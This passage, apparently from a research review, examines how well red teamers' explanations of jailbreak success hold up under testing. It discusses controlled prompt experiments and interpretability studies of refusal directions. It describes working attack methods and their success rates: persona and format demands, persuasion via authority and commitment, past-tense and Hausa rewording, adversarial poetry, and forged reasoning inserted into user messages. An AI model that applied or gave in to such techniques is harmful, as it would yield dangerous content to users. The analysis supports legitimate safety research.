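| When attackers described their approach | After success | Before starting |
| Form of the description | One of seven labels and a message | Short free text |
| Labels by other people | None | Up to six tags each on a random sample of 1,000 attacks |
| Failed attacks | Left out | Included |
| Model's replies | Removed before release | Included |
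| Did attackers know which model they faced? | Yes, judging by the survey | No, the researchers assigned it at random |

A plan written before an attack can't contain hindsight. If a worker writes "pretend to be a teacher" and then does so, the plan is good evidence that they had the idea before knowing whether it would work. Li's labels were chosen after the attack, so a red teamer may have tried five things and named the one that happened to come last.

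Because the dataset includes failures, researchers can also compare the success rates of attacks whose plans do and don't mention fiction. This would be a weak test of what caused the successes, because the workers chose their own plans and topics, and about 50 of them produced around 80% of the attacks. If a few prolific workers liked fiction and were also unusually persuasive, fiction would look more effective than it was. Researchers could use the anonymous worker identifiers in the data to compare attacks by the same person, but that person may have saved fiction for certain topics.

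The task design adds another complication. On each turn, workers saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, which the researchers say doubled their opportunities to catch bad behavior. A four-turn conversation therefore included eight replies. If each had an independent 5% chance of being harmful, about a third of these attacks would produce at least one harmful reply regardless of the worker's plan.

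The descriptions also contain little about why a plan should work. Ganguli and colleagues asked for them partly to keep workers creative and focused on one topic, so a worker could reasonably give a topic without a technique, such as "Ask about shoplifting," an answer that explains nothing about the model.

Other people wrote the tags after reading the conversation, so the tags show what an outsider would guess the attacker was thinking, but not what the attacker thought. Researchers could use them for something like the observer test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed, by checking how often attackers' plans describe intentions that the readers missed but the conversation supports. For a fair comparison, the readers would need to answer the same question as the attackers, but these readers only wrote brief descriptions.

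### Why datasets rarely record a comparison

Few people who build red-teaming datasets need to know why an attack works. Of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 20 treated red teaming as a search through a huge space of possible prompts. They judged their work mainly by how often attacks succeeded, how varied the attacks were, and how much of the space they covered. Once a prompt works, sending a slightly altered version to find out which part mattered would use up time and paid model access without adding a new attack.

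Some attacks recorded in these datasets may have succeeded only by chance. Practitioners told the interviewers that a technique could trigger a bad response once and then fail on later tries, and that they found it hard to decide whether such a prompt counted as adversarial. If the prompt stays in the dataset with a tactic label, readers will naturally assume that the tactic worked.

Practitioners can also inherit categories from earlier datasets. Ten of the 22 practitioners reused existing datasets, and they usually adopted the datasets' definitions of harm. Practitioners rarely questioned these definitions once they were in place, although one removed 100 copyright prompts because he disagreed with their labels. These categories described harms, not attacks, but tactic labels could easily spread in the same way. Later users of the data would then treat a red teamer's quick choice between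 "obfuscation" and "request framing" as correct.

Large datasets are not necessarily better. One practitioner who helped run red-teaming competitions said that a single contest produced more than two million chats, too many to hire people to read. Even if every contestant had written an honest explanation, nobody could have checked more than a small sample against the chats. Another practitioner found that a popular dataset with more than 100 labeled harmful actions mostly repeated the same actions in different words. If attacks are just as repetitive, a tactic that appears a thousand times may have far fewer than a thousand independent examples.

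Human explanations can also shape automated attacks. Li and colleagues suggest using their dataset to train language models as attackers and to design attacks that imitate successful human tactics. Yu and colleagues built an early system of this kind, in which one language model repeatedly rewrote a prompt and another rated how harmful the replies were. The system turned 729 of 766 failed prompts from their user study into successful attacks. It used three kinds of rewriting, chosen from their ablation and from watching participants: stressing that the model must not refuse, making sensitive content less obvious, and asking for more detail. The system could make up to 100 attempts per prompt, so its success rate doesn't show which kind of rewriting helped or how much of the success came from repeated attempts.

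Developers could also have an attacking model state its strategy before it writes each prompt. Like the crowdworkers' plans, the strategy would be recorded before the result was known, and a program could easily save the failures too. But the attacking model receives only the target's replies, so its explanation of why the target complied would need the same testing as a person's. The stated strategy might not describe how the attacking model arrived at its prompt, because a language model can produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason influenced what it wrote next. Researchers could check this by replacing the stated strategy with a different one and seeing whether the prompt changes to match.

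## Testing explanations by changing the prompt

Anyone with access to a model can test a red teamer's claim that a persona made a jailbreak work. They change only the persona, which is the hard part, then send each version of the prompt many times and compare how often the model complies.

### Deleting a part or replacing it

Deleting the persona also shortens the prompt and can leave later instructions referring to a character that is no longer there. If compliance falls from 70% to 40%, the persona may have contributed to compliance, or the garbled instructions may have confused the model.

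Matched replacement avoids most of these problems by swapping in a passage of similar length and tone that lacks only the property being tested. For example, a researcher could test whether it matters that the character is a teacher by changing only the occupation. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used a similar control. It compared past-tense and present-tense sentences that differed in a single word, such as "was" and "is". It left out the future tense because "will be" is longer, and every extra word lowers the total probability that a model gives a sentence.

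Whatever replaces the teacher in the prompt can also affect compliance. Replacing the teacher with an accountant might lower compliance a little, while replacing the teacher with a convicted fraudster might lower it a lot. Both results would be correct, but each compares the teacher with a different role. A researcher can try several replacements to see how much the result depends on the choice.

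Either method can miss a real cause if another part of the prompt has the same effect. Suppose a model complies with a plain request 5% of the time, and 70% of the time if the prompt includes a persona, a demand for a certain answer format, or both. If a prompt has both, removing just one leaves compliance at 70%, so neither appears to matter. Removing both lowers compliance to 5%.

### Two parts that help each other

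A factorial design tests every combination of parts. Two parts make four versions of the prompt. Suppose the model complies with them at these (invented) rates:

| | No format demand | Format demand |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2% | 40% |
| Persona | 6% | 70% |

The full prompt beats the plain request by 68 percentage points. Removing the persona reduces that lead by 30 points, and removing the format demand reduces it by 64. These reductions add up to 94 points, more than the whole lead. Adding only the persona to the plain request gains 4 points, and adding only the format demand gains 38, for a total of 42. The remaining 26 points appear only when both parts are present, so summing the removals counts them twice and summing the additions leaves them out.

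Shapley values are a way to divide the credit so that the shares add up. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised them to split the winnings of players who cooperate. You add the parts one at a time, note how much each raises the success rate when it arrives, and average over every possible order. With two parts there are two orders:

persona = ½ × [(6 − 2) + (70 − 40)] = 17

format demand = ½ × [(40 − 2) + (70 − 6)] = 51

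The shares now add up to 68. An attacker who classified this jailbreak as "role-play" named a real cause, but the format demand contributed more. About 70 of every 100 tries succeed with the full prompt, compared with about 40 without the persona and only 6 without the format demand.

Shapley values are less useful for deciding what to fix. A developer who trains the model to ignore personas will bring this attack down to 40%, and one who trains it to ignore format demands will bring it down to 6%. You can't work out either figure from the shares of 17 and 51. The shares also depend on how the researcher divides the prompt, since splitting the format demand into two parts could change the persona's share. In the earlier example, where either part was enough, each would get 32.5 points of credit even though removing just one achieves nothing.

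How the parts seem to interact also depends on whether the four rates are compared in percentage points or in odds. The persona adds 4 points without the format demand and 30 with it, so in percentage points it seems to need the format demand. But it multiplies the odds (the chance that the model complies divided by the chance that it doesn't) by nearly the same amount in both cases, about 3.1 without the format demand and 3.5 with it. When a prompt almost always fails, even a useful addition raises its success rate by only a few points, so a red teamer who sees a persona fail several times on its own and concludes that it doesn't help could easily be wrong.

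The role-play prompts that Chowdhury and colleagues tested in parts behaved in a similar way. When the persona was left out, the scenario and the closing instructions each had a larger effect on average if the other was present. Their study also shows how easily a comparison can include a second, unintended change. In their first experiments, the plain requests to the Llama and Qwen models came with a system message telling the model it was a helpful assistant, and the role-play versions did not. Some of the drop in refusals could therefore have come from the missing message. For the factorial experiment, they handled the system message the same way in all eight versions.

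Full factorial designs soon require many prompts, because each extra part doubles the number of versions. Ten parts make 1,024 versions, and sending each one 100 times takes more than 100,000 prompts. With randomly assembled attacks, like those of Timm and colleagues, researchers can estimate a technique's average effect from fewer prompts, because each technique appears alongside many different others.

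### Authority, flattery and threats

Attackers often explain a successful jailbreak in social terms, for example that the model trusted an expert or responded to praise. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven principles of persuasion that psychologists had studied in people. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated local anesthetic. They paired each persuasive prompt with a control that matched it in length, tone and context, and ran 1,000 conversations for each of the 28 combinations of principle, request and prompt version. On average, the model complied with 33.3% of the control prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

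To test authority, one prompt said that a world-famous AI developer had promised the model would help. In the control, the promise came from an unknown man "who has no knowledge of AI". Compliance was higher with the famous name, at 72% versus 32% for the insult and 95% versus 5% for the drug. This is good support for an attacker who credited the famous name, but some of the difference may come from the ignorant man lowering compliance, because his ignorance gives the model a reason to ignore the promise. A third version that gave a name and no other detail about the person would have separated the two effects.

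The model answered the same drug question 0.7% of the time in one control and 99.9% of the time in another, though none of the controls was supposed to be persuasive. The differences between controls were about as large as the effect of the strongest principle. The 99.9% rate came from the control for flattery, and adding the praise made almost no difference (99.6%). An attacker who used the flattering version would have succeeded almost every time and might well have credited the praise.

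When the researchers added three more insults and two more drugs, the average gain fell from 39 percentage points to 28. Getting the model to agree to something small first, a principle called commitment, remained the most reliable technique, but the ranking of the others changed.

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on three newer models that reason before they answer (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash). Across 126,000 conversations about six regulated substances, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. All seven principles raised compliance on all three models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The researchers had picked substances that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain. This made sense because a principle can't show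 an effect on a request that always or never succeeds, but it means that the 16-point gain applies to borderline requests.

They also improved the authority test by coming much closer to changing only one thing. In both versions of the published example, a famous chemist and a stranger are standing nearby, and only the person who asks the question changes. The famous chemist raised average compliance from 25% to 35%, a much smaller increase than in the earlier study, although the models and requests had also changed.

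Commitment again had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. The control in the published example is a weaker match here because it contains only the bare question, while in the persuasive version the model first answers an easier chemistry question. Having given one detailed answer, the model may simply continue in the same style. A conversation that opened with an unrelated question and answer would have been a better control.

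If the other prompts followed the published examples, the bare question succeeded 47% of the time, and the same question asked by the famous chemist succeeded 35% of the time. Setting the scene would then have lowered the success rate, and the chemist's fame would have reversed only part of that drop. An attacker who used the scene and succeeded would be right that a famous chemist works better than a stranger, but wrong to think that the scene helped.

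These experiments are much better evidence of which prompt changes raise compliance than of why they do. The researchers say they don't know exactly why persuasion works. Their best guess is that models learn from text in which people defer to experts and return favors. The models sometimes detected the attempt at persuasion, and one model's reasoning described the user as trying to "butter me up". An attacker could cite these results to show that naming an expert raised compliance, but not that the model respects experts.

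Threats and bribes are another popular recommendation. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tested five models on 198 science questions and 100 engineering questions, with and without added lines such as an offer of a thousand dollars or a threat to punch the model. They asked each version of each question 25 times and found no meaningful overall effect on accuracy. Two Gemini models did worse when the prompt included an email saying that the model would be shut down if it failed, because they responded to the email instead of answering the question.

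The results looked different for individual questions, where accuracy rose by up to 36 percentage points or fell by up to 35. Much of this could be chance. For a question that a model gets right half the time, the difference between two sets of 25 tries has a standard error of about 14 points. If all 198 science questions were like that, about three would change by 36 points or more in any one comparison, even if the added line did nothing. Someone who tried a tip on one of those questions would conclude that it had an effect. The study measured correct answers to exam questions, so it doesn't show whether a threat would get a model to answer something it would otherwise refuse.

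### Asking about the past

In 2024, attackers could get many models to answer a forbidden request by asking how people had done the thing in the past. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests 20 times each, and counted a request as a success if any of the 20 rewordings worked. As a control, they did the same with the future tense. An automated judge gave these results for some of the models:

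| Model | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 11% | 27% |

On GPT-4o, the future tense worked for 61% of the requests, so whatever it shares with the past-tense version, such as new wording, 20 tries and a question about some time other than now, was enough for those. The past tense itself added 27 points. Without the future-tense control, it would have seemed to account for the full 87-point gain. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the future tense hardly worked at all, so an attacker who credited the past tense would have been almost entirely right about that model, though the same explanation is incomplete for GPT-4o.

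Repeated attempts also account for part of the 88% success rate. A single past-tense rewording worked on GPT-4o 57% of the time, still far above the 1% for a direct request.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two reasons why the past tense works better. Training may have included more harmful requests about the future than about the past, or models may treat questions about history as more innocent. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. With OpenAI's o1 models, filters also blocked 78% of the present-tense requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones, so an attacker who said that the model had mistaken the request for a history question would be overlooking the filters.

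The researchers then used the explanation to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests. When these refusals made up 5% of the training examples, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0% on requests not included in the training. This is good evidence that the tense mattered, and that a model's developer can fix a correctly identified weakness. But the model also refused 22% of a set of harmless, borderline requests, up from 3%.

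Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested tense on three newer models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. They wrote 60 requests about harms relevant to West Africa, such as local fraud schemes, each in English and Hausa and in four time frames. An automated judge marked 60.0% of answers as unsafe in the present tense, 84.4% in the past tense and 42.8% in the future tense. The future tense lowered the success rate here but had raised it in 2024.

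The number of tries could explain some of this reversal, since the newer study collected only one answer for each version. The requests and models also differed. The score may not measure refusal alone. A guess about how people will cheat in exams ten years from now may contain little that anyone could use, so the judge could mark it as safe even if the model had cooperated.

Because Said and Sani crossed tense with language, their results show how two real causes can overlap. These are the unsafe answers from GPT-5.1:

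| | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Present tense | 38.3% | 70.0% |
| Past tense | 83.3% | 85.0% |

Switching from English to Hausa raised the rate of unsafe answers by 32 points when the request was in the present tense, but by only 2 when it was in the past tense. The Shapley values would be 30 points for the past tense and about 17 for Hausa. If an attacker used both and credited Hausa, a tester who translated the prompt back into English would find almost no change and might reject the explanation, even though Hausa alone would have made a large difference to the present-tense request. Each rate is based on 60 answers, so the 2-point difference could easily be chance, but the 32-point difference probably isn't. The pattern was specific to GPT-5.1. Claude 4.5 Opus gave fewer unsafe answers in Hausa than in English in both of these tenses.

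### What in a poem matters

Some attackers rewrite harmful requests as poems. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn 1,200 harmful requests into verse and tested both versions on 25 models. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8.08% with the plain requests to 43.07% with the poems. By developer, the increase ranged from 62 percentage points for DeepSeek's models to 3 for Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to the poems than to the plain requests.

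The comparison covers the same requests in both forms, so it is strong evidence that turning them into poems made many models more likely to comply. It is much weaker evidence that the verse was responsible, because a poem also has different words, more metaphor and often a story. Bisconti and colleagues say they did not separate the effects of these features. In later work by the same team, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), stories also got high success rates from a single prompt, so an attack of this general kind doesn't need verse.

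Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, tried to find which part of a poetic prompt matters, using one open model, Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 10.44% of the plain requests and 46.92% of the poems, which were on average 3.3 times as long. The model that wrote the poems was also told to "mask the original request" and to specify that the answer should not rhyme. Either the disguise or the format demand could have raised compliance, even if the verse itself had no effect.

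The team took 30 pairs of poems and plain requests, and removed or added one poetic device at a time. Removing the rhyme scheme moved 5 of the 30 poems toward refusal. Adding rhyme to the plain requests moved 7 of 30 toward an unsafe answer. In those 7 cases, the researchers found that they had replaced obviously harmful words with synonyms to make the lines rhyme, and they concluded that the new words had caused the change rather than the rhyme. Moving the harmful words from the plain requests into the poems changed the results as this explanation predicts, while swapping in fairly neutral words had no consistent effect.

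A red teamer who said "it worked because it rhymed" could have cited seven successes, each from adding rhyme to a request that had failed before, and would still have been wrong about the cause. A tester needs to check what an edit actually changed, because even a researcher who means to add only rhyme has to choose new words.

Changing a single poetic device altered the verdict in about 16% of cases on average, and the researchers found no device that was either necessary or sufficient. They suggest that many small irregularities add up. That may be right, but rewording the prompts while keeping every device might also have changed some verdicts, because some requests were borderline. Without testing such rewordings, it is hard to tell how much of the 16% comes from the devices.

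In one published example, the team removed the poetic devices from a jailbreak poem step by step, and the model kept answering until almost all of them were gone. This shows that the poem had more devices than it needed, but the last one removed was not necessarily the most important, since it was last only because of the order the team chose.

The result that is perhaps hardest to reconcile with the poetry explanation comes from a smaller set of 20 pairs that the team labeled by hand. The model gave unsafe answers to 7 of the poems and 6 of the plain versions. Twenty pairs are too few to rule out a fairly large effect, but the result fits the possibility that the large effect in the main dataset depends on how the rewriting model disguised the requests.

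### A causal graph learned from 35,000 attempts

The experiments described so far changed a feature on purpose. In *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead tried to infer causes from a large collection of attacks. They inserted 50 harmful requests into each of 100 attack templates, some from public sources and some they wrote themselves. They sent the resulting 5,000 prompts to seven models, for a total of 35,000 attempts.

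They then described each prompt with 37 features. They measured some, such as template length, with simple rules and used GPT-4o to judge others, such as whether the prompt has a commanding tone. Finally, they trained a system to learn a causal graph, a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. According to the graph, the direct causes of harmful answers include giving the model a character with idealized good qualities and asking for more task steps.

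If this worked, it would be a good way to check attackers' explanations, since one graph could cover dozens of possible causes at once. But the dataset is effectively much smaller than it looks, because most of these features belong to the template and each template appears 350 times. For example, there are only 100 templates to compare when testing whether including a good character matters.

Suppose 20 of the templates have a good character and 80 don't, and the templates' average success rates have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. The difference between the two groups would then have a standard error of about 5 points. If you treated all 35,000 attempts as independent, you would get about 0.6 points, and a difference that could easily be luck would look certain. You would need more templates to reduce the error, because trying more requests or models would not help much.

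The lack of random assignment would be a problem even with thousands of templates. People who write a detailed character may also tend to write long instructions, add background and forbid the model to refuse. If characters and long instructions usually appear together, the data can't easily show which one raises compliance. The graph also can't show the effect of a feature that the researchers didn't measure. In the poetry experiment, for example, rhyme would have looked like a cause if the researchers had measured it but not the choice of harmful words.

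The researchers' choices also shaped the graph. Before training, they used prior knowledge to rule out about 64% of the possible arrows. Their method found 213 arrows in the data, while two standard methods found 174 and 381. Pan and colleagues regard their graph as the best balance between too few arrows and too many, but a sensible number of arrows doesn't show that the arrows are right.

They tested whether the graph reflected real patterns by shuffling the data so that the features no longer matched the responses. The number of arrows fell from 213 to 78, and a score for how well the system predicted the type of response fell from 0.81 to 0.66. They take this as confirmation that the system had identified causal mechanisms. It is good evidence of an association, but shuffling would break any association, causal or not. If you recorded umbrellas and wet sidewalks every day for a year and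 then shuffled the sidewalk records, the link between them would vanish, even though umbrellas don't make sidewalks wet.

The system could also have scored well on prediction by learning how models usually responded to each template, without learning anything about task steps or characters. The researchers set aside 5,000 attempts for validation, but they balanced the training and validation sets by type of response and did not separate them by template. With so many attempts per template, almost every template probably appeared in both sets. Keeping 20 templates entirely out of training would have been a harder and more informative test.

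The closest thing to an experiment is a test of a tool that rewrites prompts to strengthen the supposed causes of jailbreak success. The tool raised success rates by 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points on the researchers' own data, but they compared it only with meaningless padding, not with an equally fluent rewrite that didn't strengthen those causes.

The graph is still a reasonable source of ideas about which features to test next. It is less useful as an independent check on attackers' explanations, because attackers wrote many of the templates. If they often put a good character and a long list of steps in the same prompts, that habit could mislead both a red teamer who credits the character and a system that learns from the templates. Building new templates that independently include or omit each feature at random would remove this correlation.

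## What happens inside models across many jailbreaks

Experiments on prompts can show that a persona raises compliance, but not what the persona does to the model. To test an explanation such as "it stopped seeing the request as dangerous", researchers have to read and edit the numbers a model computes. Nearly all of this work therefore uses open models, most of them small.

### Directions, steering and probes

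A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a list of numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. You can picture each list as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a direction as an arrow in that space.

To find a direction for harmful requests, researchers run the model on many harmful and many harmless requests and subtract the averages:

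r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests).

They can then add some amount of r to the activations while the model is working, which is called steering, or remove the direction altogether. Let r̂ be the same arrow scaled to length 1. For an activation x, the product r̂ᵀx measures how far x extends along the arrow, and the formula for removing that part is

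x′ = x − (r̂ᵀx) r̂.

In two dimensions, suppose r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (10, 5). Then r̂ᵀx = 6 + 4 = 10, and x′ = (10, 5) − (6, 8) = (4, −3). The new activation has no component along r̂, and its component at right angles to r̂ is unchanged. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) still uses these formulas on 8-billion-parameter models.

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something, such as whether a request is harmful. If it predicts well, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it in choosing its answer. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's answer changes.

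*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) shows that the two tests can give very different results. It studied an attack in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. A monitor that read a harmfulness signal caught every harmful prompt under attack with no false alarms. But strengthening the same signal in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did not make the model refuse harmful requests selectively. The best settings restored refusal on 71 to 83% of harmful requests but also made the model refuse 40 to 50% of harmless ones.

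### One direction for refusal

The best-known result in this area suggested that refusal depends on a single direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared 128 harmful instructions with 128 harmless ones to get a candidate direction at every layer for each formatting token between the user's text and the reply. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal without changing much else.

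Removing this direction made the models answer harmful requests they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The effect of removing the direction could also depend on the system prompt. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of the harmful requests in one benchmark when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default one.

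Arditi and colleagues also examined one jailbreak, a string of apparent nonsense found by computer search, by adding it to the end of 128 harmful requests. In a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the string lowered the refusal signal to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The model's attention heads, which carry information between tokens, help explain why. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal signal normally drew on the harmful request, but they drew on the nonsense string instead when it was attached.

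This result covers only one string on one small model, so it doesn't show that attackers' categories all describe ways of weakening the same signal. Arditi and colleagues also warn that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Because of that uncertainty, a drop in the signal would fit both the explanation that the model didn't see the harm and the explanation that it saw the harm but answered anyway.

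### Recognizing harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to tell these two explanations apart. They had noticed that models refuse much less often if the formatting tokens after the user's text are missing, so they compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt. The informative cases were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Activations at the end of the request grouped mostly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

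Each position gives its own direction, and in Llama 2 the two are nearly at right angles (their cosine similarity is about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction). Adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to tell them apart. They asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

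One reader objected that "No" answers the question rather than refusing to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that their refusal direction may mostly produce the words of a refusal rather than a decision to decline. This weakens the claim about refusal, but the harmfulness direction still changed how the model classified a request.

Jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal overall, but some left the harmfulness signal high. Among persuasion prompts that succeeded against Qwen2, a detector based on the model's own harmfulness signal still classified 75% correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety filter. A red teamer who said these prompts worked by convincing the model that the request was innocent would probably have been wrong about most of them.

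Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, used the same two signals to compare three attacks. One gives the model a persona without rules, one has another language model keep rewording the request, and one disguises the request as computer code. For successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, the signals in a late layer looked like this before the model began its reply:

| Prompt | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
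|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High |
| Persona | High | Low |
| Rewording | Low | High |
| Code disguise | Low | Low |

The researchers found similar patterns in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The persona result also agrees with what Chowdhury and colleagues found in role-play attacks.

The explanation "it didn't notice the request was harmful" therefore fits the rewording attack fairly well and the persona attack badly. Red teamers' tactic labels might not reveal this difference. The form Li's red teamers filled in puts both fiction and emotional appeals under "request framing", so someone could easily give that label to both attacks, even though they had opposite effects on these two signals.

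For the persona and rewording attacks, both signals became strong again once the model was writing its answer, but by then it was already complying. An attacker's claim that the model never recognized the harm may therefore be true of how it read the prompt but not of what happened a few words into the reply.

The rewording result is also a problem for the single-direction account, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was high. Chua and colleagues say in their summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but their measurements of the rewording attack don't fit that claim. They tested only one attack of each kind, so the table can't show whether other personas or rewordings would have the same effect.

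They then trained the models so that harmful requests would activate both signals together. If their account is right, this should help more against attacks that leave one signal high than against the code disguise, which lowers both. On Llama, the rewording attack's success rate fell from 47% to 6%, while the code disguise's fell only from 35% to 29%.

This fits the account but doesn't confirm it, because the code disguise may simply be harder to train against. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, with no attempt to link the signals, reduced the rewording attack to 4.7% but left the code disguise at 45.5%.

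### Whether different attacks share a mechanism

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) asked whether jailbreaks that look different work alike. They compared 25 types of jailbreak and found that prompts with similar content had similar activations. For each type, they computed a direction from the difference in activations between requests with the jailbreak and the same requests without it. Subtracting one type's direction made the model more resistant to other types, including some with very different content.

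This is good evidence that attackers' labels can put attacks in different categories even when a single intervention would stop them all, but weaker evidence that those attacks work in the same way. A direction taken from successful jailbreaks probably includes a drop in the refusal signal, so subtracting that direction would restore the signal no matter how an attack had lowered it.

Ball and colleagues investigated whether jailbreaks share a common mechanism, which is to weaken the model's perception of harm. Effective jailbreaks did noticeably reduce the harmfulness signal, but the size of the reduction did not correspond to how often each type succeeded. The researchers describe this part of their evidence as correlational. It is also hard to reconcile with the persona results, where the harmfulness signal stayed high. The studies define their harmfulness directions differently, which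 could explain some of the conflict.

He, Wang and colleagues also report in *JailbreakScope* that, across seven kinds of attack and five models, jailbreaks generally strengthened the parts of the model that favor an agreeable opening such as "Sure" and weakened the parts that favor "Sorry". But the researchers scored each part by how much it contributed to those words. If a jailbroken reply begins by agreeing, some parts must have contributed more to agreement or less to refusal, whatever the attack did earlier. It would be more informative if the same few parts changed under every attack.

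In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case for separate mechanisms. They built a dataset of 10,800 attempts by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, and ran them on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained probes to predict, from the activation at the prompt's last token, whether each attempt would succeed. On equal numbers of successes and failures, where guessing would be right half the time, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two.

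Kirch and colleagues next trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods at a time and tested each probe on the method left out. Accuracy often fell below chance, and the average was typically under 70%. The probes transferred better only in a Mistral model without explicit safety training. They conclude that different methods exploit different features of the prompt.

Like the system Pan and colleagues trained, the probes could instead have learned to recognize the attack and predict its usual result. Suppose five methods succeed 90% of the time and five succeed 10% of the time, and attackers use them equally often. A probe that only recognizes the method would be right on 90% of attempts. With a new method, it would have no useful information, and it could do worse than chance if a successful method resembled an unsuccessful one.

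Success rates in the dataset varied widely by method. On the Mistral model, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best one more than 90%. The random split also put examples of every method in both the training and test data. We would therefore expect this kind of shortcut to transfer poorly even if all ten methods shared a mechanism. Kirch and colleagues accept that there might be universal features their probes could not detect.

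To test whether the probed features affect behavior, the researchers edited activations until a probe predicted that the jailbreak would succeed or fail. Edits based on nonlinear probes, which can combine activations in more complicated ways than a weighted sum, worked best. Edits toward success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, and edits toward failure reduced it by more than a simple round of safety fine-tuning did. The researchers kept only edits that left the models' scores on a general knowledge test about the same, so the changes were not caused by the models breaking down.

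These edits show that the probes had found features that can change compliance, which the probes' accuracy alone could not show. But the team tested the edits on 100 plain harmful requests with no jailbreak attached, so the results don't show that any of the 35 methods succeeded by changing those features. It would also be surprising for the edits to work so well on these requests if each feature belonged to one attack method.

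In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), intervening on eight attention heads that attacks tend to suppress raised the success rate from 0% to over 95%. The paper concludes that suppressing these heads is enough to get past refusal, but may not be the only way real attacks do it.

Different directions can also have much the same effect. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control refusal, where Arditi's team had looked for one. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), 11 categories of refusal, such as safety refusals and "I'm not able to do that" refusals, each had a distinct direction, but steering with any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests more often and refusing harmless ones more often. So two kinds of jailbreak may affect a model's answer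 in the same way even if they leave different traces in its activations.

These results suggest that attacks can have quite different effects on how a model processes a request, but many end up weakening refusal. The rewording attack that left the refusal signal high is an exception, and nobody has shown how common such exceptions are. Attackers' labels may capture differences in how attacks begin, but a defense that restores refusal directly might work on attacks with many different labels.

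A proper test of attackers' labels would group methods by label before training the probes. If a probe trained on some role-play attacks predicted the success of other role-play attacks better than it predicted the success of encoded requests, the label would reflect something about how the model processes those attacks. Kirch and colleagues held out single methods rather than families, so their results don't settle this. Maple and colleagues call the 17 narrowest categories in their benchmark "mechanisms", but these categories describe ways of getting around a model's safety controls and are not based on activations.

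### An absurd reason that works

Labels can also mislead by describing a prompt's content when its effect comes from its style. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how models identify the source of each part of their input. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's messages, web pages and its own earlier reasoning as one stream of text. Hidden tags mark where each part came from, and the model should give more weight to its own reasoning than to a stranger's web page.

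The team's attack adds a passage to the user's message that imitates the private reasoning a model writes before it answers. The passage gives a reason why the request is allowed. Across six OpenAI models and 313 harmful requests, plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. Requests with the forged reasoning succeeded about 60% of the time on average, ranging from 17% on the most resistant GPT-5 model to over 80% on three others.

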